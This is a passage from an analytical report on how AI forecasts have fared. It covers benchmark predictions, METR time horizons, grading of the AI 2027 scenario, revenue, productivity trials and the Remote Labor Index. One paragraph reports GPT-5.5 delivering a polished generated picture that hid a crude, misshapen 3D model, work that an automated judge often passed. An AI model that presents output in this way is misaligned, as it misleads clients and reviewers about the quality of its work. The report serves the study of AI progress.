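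Sarma and colleagues argue that an AI scenario can be useful for planning even if its probability is well below 50%. Defence planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because the war is plausible, would matter enormously and needs years of preparation. A scenario can also show how one decision affects the next, which a median date can't do. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening does not help a minister who needs to know whether a particular policy would change that chance.

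This is a good defence of writing scenarios, but not of planning around only one. *AI 2027* prepares people for a company that automates its own research within a couple of years. If transformative AI comes in 2035 instead, Ord writes, different companies might lead, China might make its own advanced chips, and unemployment might have turned voters against AI. Some of the best preparations for that world, such as founding a research field or training students, would look like a waste of time to someone who expected transformative AI by 2028.

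A scenario is also more useful if readers know which events would show that it is happening. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: agents completing software projects that take several weeks without help, and AI automating more than half of AI research. The first tests goal pursuit on work that someone else has specified. Whether the second has happened depends on what counts as research. If research means writing code and running experiments, the leading companies may already have automated more than half of it, but if it includes deciding which experiments to run, there is much less evidence so far that they have.

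## How have the forecasts fared?

Nobody can yet check a forecast that puts human-level AI in 2040, but forecasters have also made many smaller predictions, and the dates of some of these have passed. Some are about exams and puzzles, which test reasoning, and others are about the long tasks that agents carry out or the effects of AI, such as the money it earns. If forecasters had always been too cautious about reasoning and too bold about agents, for example, readers could correct today's forecasts accordingly.

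The oldest predictions were about all human abilities at once. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and the experts' dates closely resembled those of amateurs and those that had already failed. This is a good reason to distrust a confident date, but it is little evidence of whether forecasters tend to guess too early or too late, because many of the dates were still in the future and few predictions came with a probability or a clear definition.

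### Exam scores rose faster than forecasters expected

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The best known were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test. At the time, AI systems could solve about 7% of the MATH problems, and the forecasters expected 52% by 2025. Steinhardt found that figure startling and wasn't sure his own range would have included 50%. A Google model reached 50.3% in 2022.

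In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt writes that the first year's results fell in the far right tail of the forecasts, and that he and the experts he talked to also underestimated progress. A little of the error came from the contest's website, which limited how wide a forecast could be. One participant, commenting on *AI forecasting one year in*, thought this limit might have pushed the MMLU result outside their 90% interval. The MATH result would very probably have been above their 95th percentile even without the limit.

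The 169 participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been resolved by 2025. Experts had assigned probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the results that language models achieved on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test, while superforecasters had assigned 9%, 7% and 20%. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had thought 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%.

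All four questions depended on how fast language models improved, so the superforecasters probably made one large mistake that affected all four forecasts. If the questions were unrelated, their probabilities would multiply to about 3 in 100,000. The superforecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Their median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 32 times the true amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

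The institute's later expert panel, LEAP, also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems. The panel forecast a score of 14%, but models reached 33%.

One group did get a reasoning forecast right. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict AI progress in 2025, and 421 people answered. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual figure at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score was only 2% when the survey opened. OpenAI then announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, which made the question much easier for anyone who answered after that.

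Half of these respondents expected HLMI by 2030, which is unusually optimistic. Those who did predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest but were no more accurate, so the survey gives little evidence that optimists forecast AI better.

### Predicting an agent's score a year ahead

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted how agents would do at the start of 2026 on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software repairs, Cybench of tasks from professional hacking competitions, and RE-Bench of open-ended machine learning problems, on which a score of 1 equals that of a human expert. They used two formulas:

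rating = c × release date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The first formula is a straight line through the ratings of the best models of their time. The second uses the S-shaped curve σ to convert a rating into a benchmark score. Ratings are a useful intermediate step because nearly every leading model has one, while only a few have scores on a given agent benchmark.

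Pimpale and colleagues tested the method on past data by fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. Its typical error on six ordinary benchmarks was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a formula that predicted scores directly from the date. But some of the test periods were only two months long, so they were weak evidence of how accurate a forecast for the following year would be.

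They also had to account for how much an agent's scaffold, the software built around the model, helps it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the SWE-bench problems with their own simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. So they made a low forecast for simple scaffolds and a high one for the best available.

The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were 54% and 87%, and the best score by the end of 2025 was 80.9%. The forecasts for the other two benchmarks were clearly too low. For Cybench they were 55% and 66%, but agents reached 82%. For RE-Bench the forecast was 0.73, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13, although this result covers only five of the seven problems. The central estimate for when agents would match the experts on RE-Bench was December 2026, about a year too late. Its 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, a range so wide that it would have been hard to prove wrong.

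Pimpale and colleagues had identified a likely cause in advance. They warned that progress might be faster than they predicted because they had fitted their curves mostly to models from before companies trained models to reason at length.

AI Digest's respondents forecast the same three benchmarks by judgment. They came very close on RE-Bench, with a median of 1.1. They were 20 points too low on Cybench, partly because many of them expected companies not to publish high hacking scores. They forecast 60% on OSWorld, the test of operating a desktop computer, but the best agent scored 72.6%.

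The survey's forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, with a median of 88%. That score may have been close to impossible, because Epoch AI had run many models on the benchmark and no model had solved about 13% of the problems. A single model would have had to solve more problems than all of those runs combined. Faulty problems may also have held scores down, though Epoch AI doubted this when it wrote up the results. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors published a few months after the survey opened, overestimated progress even more. It forecast a score of 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best model had 74.5%.

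### METR's trend, one year later

METR's trend of March 2025 is the simplest forecast of goal pursuit to check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and METR's doubling time was about seven months. Extending the trend by 13 months gives

60 minutes × 2^(13/7) ≈ 3.6 hours in March 2026

and four hours in April. That April Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, and METR put the horizon of an early version at 16 hours or more. On the seven-month trend, no model would have got there until June 2027.

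METR's change of tasks in January 2026 probably explains only part of the difference. The new tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5, but lowering the 16 hours by as much still leaves more than ten hours, over two and a half times the forecast. The larger error came from including the slower years before 2024 in the average. A forecast based on the four-month doubling time from the later part of METR's chart would have been about 11 hours for April 2026.

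Even close observers have repeatedly underestimated progress. In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, says the forecast already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

Other predictions about agents are harder to judge because they leave out the success rate. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public statements, includes the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser's expectation that models would be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by the middle of 2026. If success half the time is enough, this came true months early, since Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. It didn't come true on METR's figures if the standard is 80%, because Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at that rate was only about four hours.

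Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Because he wrote "might" and named no measure, his forecast can't be proved wrong. Coding agents gave it some support. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that its coding agent was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025. The same review finds that agents for everyday errands struggled to attract users. Andrej Karpathy predicted in October 2025 that working agents would take about a decade, and most of that time remains.

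### Three forecasters in November 2023

In November 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, brought Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil together for a three-hour written debate. They began by estimating when AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was four years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. None of these dates has arrived, but the three also described what they expected to happen beforehand.

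Erdil expected AI to win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in perhaps five years, and expected there to be AI companies with revenues of about $30 billion a year in ten years. AI reached gold-medal level after 20 months. OpenAI's annualised revenue was already about $20 billion by the end of 2025, just over two years after the forecast.

In his conversation with Barnett in 2025, Erdil said he had been too pessimistic on both counts. The revenue bothered him more. He had expected revenue growth to slow as the companies got bigger, but it had hardly slowed. He considered revenue a more objective measure than mathematics scores and far more relevant to economic growth. He had cut his median forecast for remote work from 40 years to 30, and later moved it to 2045.

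Barnett asked Erdil why, if his forecasts kept moving in one direction, he didn't move them all the way at once. A forecaster who can predict the direction of his next revision should make it now. Erdil answered that he hadn't revised his forecasts often enough to show a bias. That answer was reasonable with one or two revisions, but each further revision in the same direction makes it less convincing.

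Erdil's description of what AI would still be bad at has held up better. He thought AI would help engineers a great deal but might lose track over long chains of thought and have poor intuitions about which research directions were promising. In 2026, models designed poor AI tests for METR, which fits the second weakness. But Erdil was describing the early 2030s, so progress over the next several years could still prove him wrong.

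Cotra's errors went both ways. In comments she added to the debate in early 2025, she wrote that agents had improved at programming tasks of a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. She had also expected agents that could do half an hour of programming to arrive at about the same time as an assistant that could book flights, reserve restaurants and buy simple goods well enough for her to use it, but only the programming agents had arrived. She counted this as some evidence for later dates, whereas Kokotajlo thought that such assistants might appear only a year or two before superintelligence.

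Kokotajlo had sketched a route to superintelligence in six stages. The first three, from early 2024 to early 2025, would bring larger models and a general-purpose agent. In the fourth, in the third quarter of 2025, millions of people would treat a newer agent as a co-worker and trust it with their passwords. In the fifth, in early 2026, AI would do nearly all of one company's machine learning research. The sixth, superintelligence, would follow in the third quarter of 2026. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each estimated the probability they would give to AGI by 2027 if they saw each stage happen. For the fourth stage, Kokotajlo wrote 90%, Cotra 75% and Erdil 30%.

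The last stage did not happen on time. In a later comment on *AI Timelines*, LessWrong's copy of the debate, Kokotajlo judged that the world had roughly reached the fourth stage, a few months late. By his own numbers, he should then have been close to 90% sure of AGI by 2027. Yet his more recent forecast gives only a 27% chance that AI will match top human experts by 2028. "AGI" and "matching top experts" may not be exactly the same event, and he had said the stages were a thought experiment, not his median forecast. Another likely reason for the difference is that the fourth stage didn't look as he had imagined, because agents became co-workers for programmers much more than for everyone else. Erdil had warned during the debate that the stages were too vague to tell whether they had happened.

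Afterwards Kokotajlo and Erdil looked for a single event that would distinguish their views. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't write code, had a list of machine learning experiments he wanted to run. He thought AI assistants would probably be able to build most of them for him within four years, while Erdil thought they probably wouldn't be able to within 15. Agents now complete METR's week-long software tasks about half the time, which makes Kokotajlo's forecast look much stronger, although those tasks are more clearly defined than his ideas for experiments.

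In 2025, Erdil said that better Pokémon play and rapid improvement on a benchmark of agency he could trust were among the things that would change his mind. Most people would accept the rise in METR's time horizons and OSWorld scores since then as meeting the benchmark condition, though Erdil might reasonably object that a program can check nearly all of METR's tasks. His harder Pokémon condition, that models succeed at games whose walkthroughs they have never read, is still unresolved.

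### Money, code and public opinion

AI Digest's respondents made their worst mistake on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used a number for OpenAI that was several months old. Epoch AI calculates that the up-to-date figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, so their forecasts would still have been far too low.

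Cotra, who came third out of the 421 respondents, made the same mistake. On Planned Obsolescence, she describes her 2025 forecasts as somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. Her errors run opposite to the usual complaint that AI does well on tests but disappoints in use.

On public opinion, the respondents' forecasts were too high instead of too low. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Some of those with the highest forecasts had expected job losses to alarm people.

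The survey also covered the risk levels OpenAI assigns to its own models. Respondents gave a 65% chance that the company would raise its rating for model autonomy from low to medium, and a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers from medium to high. OpenAI raised both ratings. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give much useful help to someone with only basic training in biology. These outcomes depend on a company's judgment of its own products, so they are weaker evidence than a benchmark score.

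Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most disputed forecast of this kind. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. That autumn he maintained that the first part had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. But he had not limited the prediction to such companies, and it was too bold for software in general. Anthropic itself did not report a figure above 90% until 2026.

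Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gives Anthropic some credit for making its larger forecast at all, but suggests the forecast would have been better with more precise wording and predictions of what should happen first.

### Scenarios marked by their own authors

In 2021 Kokotajlo published a year-by-year story called "What 2026 Looks Like". Scott Alexander, who later wrote *AI 2027* with him, praises it extravagantly in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* but lists some things it got wrong. Two events happened earlier than Kokotajlo predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022 rather than 2025. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen.

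In the story, the age of the AI assistant has also "finally dawned" at the beginning of 2026. By then, coding agents were in heavy use but agents for shopping and travel were not, so whether this came true depends on the kind of assistant.

*AI 2027* has many more numbers to check. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with events and estimated that, overall, progress on the numerical predictions had run at about 65% of the story's pace. It later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, a year of the story takes about 18 months, so the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected computing power to grow more slowly in future.

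The graders reached 65% by averaging within each category first and then across categories. Giving all 15 predictions equal weight would have produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders preferred the lower figure because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which they regard as a weaker sign of progress than the models' abilities. The choice is easier to trust because it lowered the score of their own scenario.

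Their result for time horizons is more debatable. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error. A forecaster can fairly explain such a mistake, but readers in 2025 had only the published curve, which predicted faster growth than occurred.

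The result for how much AI speeds up research is the least reliable, because the graders compared their original estimate with their own newer one. One of them explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that the low mark came mostly from a changed view of how much AI had helped in the first place, and less from slow growth afterwards. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year compared with $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025 instead of the predicted June.

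In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said he and his coauthors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. They knew that vague claims are more likely to come true, but chose to make specific ones. When Lifland helped grade the scenario, his own median forecast for fully automated coding was the early 2030s, so he roughly expected progress to be slower than in the scenario (a pace below 1).

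### Do the errors run in different directions?

The table lists the main forecasts with a checkable outcome. "Too cautious" means that events moved faster or further than the forecast.

| Kind | Forecast | Prediction | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Simon, 1965 | Machines able to do any human work by 1985 | Did not happen | Too bold |
| Reasoning | Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | 52% on MATH by 2025 | 50.3% in 2022 | Too cautious |
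| Reasoning | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold level in July 2025 | Too cautious |
| Reasoning | Erdil, 2023 | Olympiad gold in about five years | 20 months | Too cautious |
| Reasoning | AI Digest survey, 2024 | 40% on FrontierMath by end of 2025 | 40.7% | About right |
| Goal pursuit | AI Digest survey, 2024 | 1.1 on RE-Bench by end of 2025 | 1.13 | About right |
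| Goal pursuit | AI Digest survey, 2024 | 62% on Cybench, 60% on OSWorld | 82% and 72.6% | Too cautious |
| Goal pursuit | AI Digest survey, 2024 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | Too bold |
| Goal pursuit | Pimpale and colleagues, 2025 | 54 to 87% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026 | 80.9% | Within range |
| Goal pursuit | Pimpale and colleagues, 2025 | 55 to 66% on Cybench, 0.73 on RE-Bench | 82% and 1.13 | Too cautious |
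| Goal pursuit | METR's trend, 2025 | Four-hour horizon in April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Too cautious |
| Goal pursuit | *AI 2027*, 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too bold |
| Goal pursuit | Cotra, 2023 | Everyday assistants alongside half-hour coding agents | Coding agents only, by early 2025 | Too bold |
| Effects | Erdil, 2023 | AI company revenue of $30 billion in ten years | About $20 billion in two | Too cautious |
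| Effects | AI Digest survey, 2024 | Combined revenue of $16 billion by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too cautious |
| Effects | *AI 2027*, 2025 | OpenAI revenue of $18 billion by end of 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly too cautious |
| Effects | AI Digest survey, 2024 | 2% of Americans name technology as the top problem | About 0.6% | Too bold |
| Effects | Kokotajlo, 2021 | A rise in AI-generated propaganda | Did not happen | Too bold |
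| Effects | Amodei, 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within six months | Above 90% at Anthropic in 2026 | Disputed; too bold for software in general |

Only the forecasts about reasoning erred clearly in one direction. Forecasts about agents mostly underestimated performance on tasks graded by a program and overestimated it on errands for ordinary people. Forecasts about AI's effects underestimated how much customers would pay and overestimated how much the public would worry. So a reader who knows only that a forecast is about agents or the economy can't tell which way to correct it.

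A forecast's accuracy may depend as much on how it was made as on its subject. In the 2023 debate, Kokotajlo argued that the rule that everything takes longer than planned applies to forecasts built by imagining a series of steps, but not to measured trends. He pointed out that nobody extrapolating decades of steady progress in computer chips halves the slope to be safe. The record partly supports him. METR's trend and most of the predictions from the two-step formula were too cautious, while progress has been slower than *AI 2027* and his own six stages predicted.

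There are exceptions. AI Digest's respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench, partly because they assumed that a fast rise would continue to the top of the scale, and the 2021 story's prediction about Diplomacy was years too late. Still, trend extrapolation is hard to beat. In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than a rule that extended existing trends. But that comparison covers all 38 resolved questions, most of which had nothing to do with AI.

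The table's rows are also less independent than they look. Two of the three bold forecasts about agents concern the same benchmark, and all the revenue forecasts concern the same few companies during the same boom. A single misjudgment of how fast customers would adopt chatbots and coding agents could explain every revenue error.

Selection affects the record. AI Digest recruited mostly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and its respondents were far more bullish than the researchers in the large expert surveys. People remember "What 2026 Looks Like" because so much of it came true, and nobody has gathered the forgotten stories of 2021 to compare it with. Most graders were also close to the forecasts. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on that scenario praised his earlier "What 2026 Looks Like", and Epoch AI wrote up AI Digest's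 survey together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The graders' closeness matters little for a benchmark score, which anyone can look up, but a good deal for a judgment such as "roughly at stage four".

Timing also skews the record of failed forecasts. A forecast of AGI by 2026 can already be checked, but until 2060, a forecast of AGI in that year can be proved wrong only if AGI arrives sooner. The first dated forecasts to fail will therefore be those with the earliest dates, whether AGI turns out to be near or far off.

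Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Even a good record on short questions may not show whose long-range dates deserve trust. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' beliefs about the risks of the coming century. The next group of questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

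## Has more capable AI had the effects that were forecast?

AI companies have earned more than most forecasters expected, but the world economy still grows at roughly 3% a year, well short of the sustained 5% that Erdil and Barnett would count as a big acceleration. Forecasters who use test scores to predict when AI will transform the economy can be wrong because the scores overstate what AI does at work or, even if the scores are accurate, because AI speeds up only some of the steps in a job.

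### One slow step can hold up the rest

Suppose that a researcher spends 60% of her time writing code and the rest reading, planning and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding instant, each project still takes 40% of the time it used to, so she finishes two and a half times as many. The general formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, is

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

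where f is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share becomes.

| Share of the work sped up | Three times faster | Ten times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.9 | 9.2 | 100 |

Making 60% of the work instant saves only as much time as making 90% of it three times as fast. Once AI is very fast, nearly all further gains come from extending it to the remaining steps, so forecasts of explosive progress depend heavily on the tasks AI does worst.

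The formula assumes that every project still needs the same steps in the same proportions. In practice, people do more of whatever AI has made faster. METR (2026) gives the example of researchers who use AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. The dashboard would have taken much longer without AI, but it isn't very important to the project, so they have worked faster without producing much more of value. The formula can also be too pessimistic, because AI might make it possible to skip a slow step, for instance with a simulation accurate enough to replace a laboratory test.

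Nobody has measured what share of research needs goal pursuit, but a hypothetical example in which a scientist works 40 hours a week shows why that share matters. She spends 10 hours on questions that a good answer would settle, such as what an error message means, and 20 on carrying experiments through to a result. She spends the other 10 choosing what to study and persuading colleagues. A system that answered her questions instantly would raise her output by a third (1 / 0.75). An agent that also ran the experiments instantly would raise it fourfold (1 / 0.25). Better answers alone couldn't raise her output by more than a third unless they made some of the experiments unnecessary.

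A question-answering system can probably take over a smaller share of office work than it seems. Epoch AI uses examples from one researcher's inbox to explain why people still write their own emails when language models can draft a reasonable one in seconds. Answering an email about a job required knowing whether he wanted the job and when he was free to talk. Following up on a project required knowing what he and a colleague had said in an earlier conversation. Writing the email is easier than working out what it should say, and the two are hard to separate.

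Epoch AI also cites an estimate that about 35% of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely. If those tasks take up the same share of working time, and AI did all of them instantly while everything else stayed the same, output would rise by about 54%. Spread over ten years, that adds 4.4% a year. Together with ordinary growth of about 2%, it would exceed Erdil and Barnett's 5% mark but fall far short of 30%. The calculation leaves out robots, new inventions and reinvestment of the extra output, so anyone who expects 30% growth has to expect the rest to come from these.

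### A country of geniuses or a great many ordinary workers

Karnofsky argued in 2021 that automating research could be enough to transform the world. He used the name PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", for AI that does essentially all the human work behind such progress. Since that work includes AI research, each advance in AI could speed up the next. Amodei made a similar forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a system smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields. He expected it to make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, but not in weeks, because experiments on living things and clinical trials take time.

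Erdil and Barnett expect most of the impact to come from AI doing ordinary work across the whole economy, such as extracting resources, organising labour, manufacturing and routine maintenance. Barnett points out that researchers in biology receive a very small fraction of all pay. Erdil doubts the usual reply that researchers are worth far more than their salaries because everyone else can use their discoveries. Barnett adds that even if this were true, an AI company couldn't collect most of that value, so it would have little reason to devote most of its computing power to biology.

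Barnett's argument is weaker against automated AI research, because a company that improves its own models keeps much of the benefit. That makes AI research the most likely place for PASTA to start, but it may not then spread to the rest of science. Erdil describes mathematics as one input to a process with "probably hundreds of bottlenecks", so automating it would not suddenly produce a stream of exotic technologies. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises a related criticism by JS Denain and Anson Ho, who argue that predictions of nanotechnology and near-light-speed spacecraft often rest entirely on how capable AI will be, with no serious analysis of how hard such things are to build.

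Neither route could run in full on systems that only answer questions. Amodei's definition requires the system to complete tasks lasting days or weeks by itself, and PASTA includes carrying out experiments. But research could get much further on answers alone than ordinary work could, because a proof or the design of a molecule is itself an answer. Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would rank possible experiments and leave people to run them, which would help most in fields where experiments are quick to run. Few jobs, by contrast, consist only of giving answers. Call centre workers, for example, also have to issue refunds, check that they arrived and deal with customers who have moved house.

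If AI reasoning stays well ahead of goal pursuit, its effects should appear first in mathematics and theory, and national output should change much less. A forecaster who expects broad automation has to forecast goal pursuit directly, because almost every step toward automation relies on goal pursuit.

### What happened when programmers got AI

Agents do best at software, and researchers have studied their effects most closely there. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites early experiments in which developers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56% faster with AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomized whether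 developers could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

METR, which ran the trial, started another in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. The results are also hard to interpret because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without it. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. METR believes the true gain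 is likely to be larger than its figures, but calls them very weak evidence of its size.

Self-reported gains are much higher. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. Their median estimates were a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work, depending on the wording, and a threefold increase in speed. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of only two, and it was confident that both had exaggerated.

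Company records don't depend on people's memories. He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a batch of changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before accepting. The company met the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09.

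Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate from this comparison was a gain of 1.46 times. Two other methods gave gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, although these methods tend to understate an effect that grows with use. The size of the effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, so its results are a better guide to what is possible than to what happens at the average firm.

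The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the gain didn't come simply from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of it. But the extra code created a bottleneck in review. Pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and reviewers by only 1.5, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The company relieved the pressure mainly by letting software do more of the reviewing. Human reviewers looked at 89% of pull requests before the change and 68% after it, and the share on which they left a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but slower damage, such as code that nobody understands, is still possible.

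More code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software either. According to MIT Sloan's account of a 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. Both figures fit the bottleneck formula if coding was about 36% of the work behind each release, coding became 2.8 times as fast, and nothing else changed. This fit proves little, because some of the extra activity may have been worthless, and a fall in the quality of releases could also explain why downloads didn't rise to match. Still, a forecaster who used lines of code to measure AI's effect on the economy would have overestimated it several times over.

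### Whole projects for paying clients

Outside software, the best test of finished work is the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents 240 freelance projects that people had already completed for money. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of them from freelancers, along with the client's instructions and files. The projects include product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis, and took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version and whether it meets the brief as well as the original did. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects.

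By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's score corresponds to 38 of 240 projects, with a margin of error of about five points either way. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* notes that an earlier score of 16.1% covered only 218 projects and would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the rest.

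Part of the improvement came from a better set-up. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5's budget was $150 per project, while the median freelancer had charged $200. If Fable 5 spent the full budget every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950 ($150 / 0.158), not counting the cost of sorting the good work from the bad. A client who knew in advance which jobs suited AI would pay far less.

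Telling good work from bad is itself difficult. On one architecture job, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the attractive picture of a bathroom that it delivered. The three-dimensional model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen, but a reviewer who looked only at the picture would have missed this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to save money, and it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had passed 6.3%. Forecasts that rely on machine-graded results for this kind of work may therefore be nearly three times too high, even if the ranking of models is right.

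The index also limits how far anyone can extend the trend in time horizons. Agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. In minutes, they could finish some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, yet they failed at transcribing music or playtesting a game, which a professional can do quickly. A forecast based on task length would therefore be of very little use to a freelancer trying to work out which of her jobs was at risk.

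The projects are closer to real work than most tests, but Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, jobs that required dealing with people, and jobs whose results take time to appear. The score therefore covers the part of freelance work that suits an agent best in those respects. It is also based on jobs that clients commissioned in the past, and what they commission may change. *Work at the Frontier*, which OpenAI published with the freelance marketplace Upwork in November 2026, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies have a commercial interest in that finding, but it suggests that demand for freelancers can shift to different work as well as shrink.

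### AI research inside and outside the companies

If PASTA is starting, the AI companies should see it first, and most of the evidence comes from them. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", which still means working under human supervision. By these ratings, the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. But Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

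The two claims are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to take over at least half of the work. Claude presumably also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the speedup could be higher. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before is consistent with either 1.35 or a higher figure.

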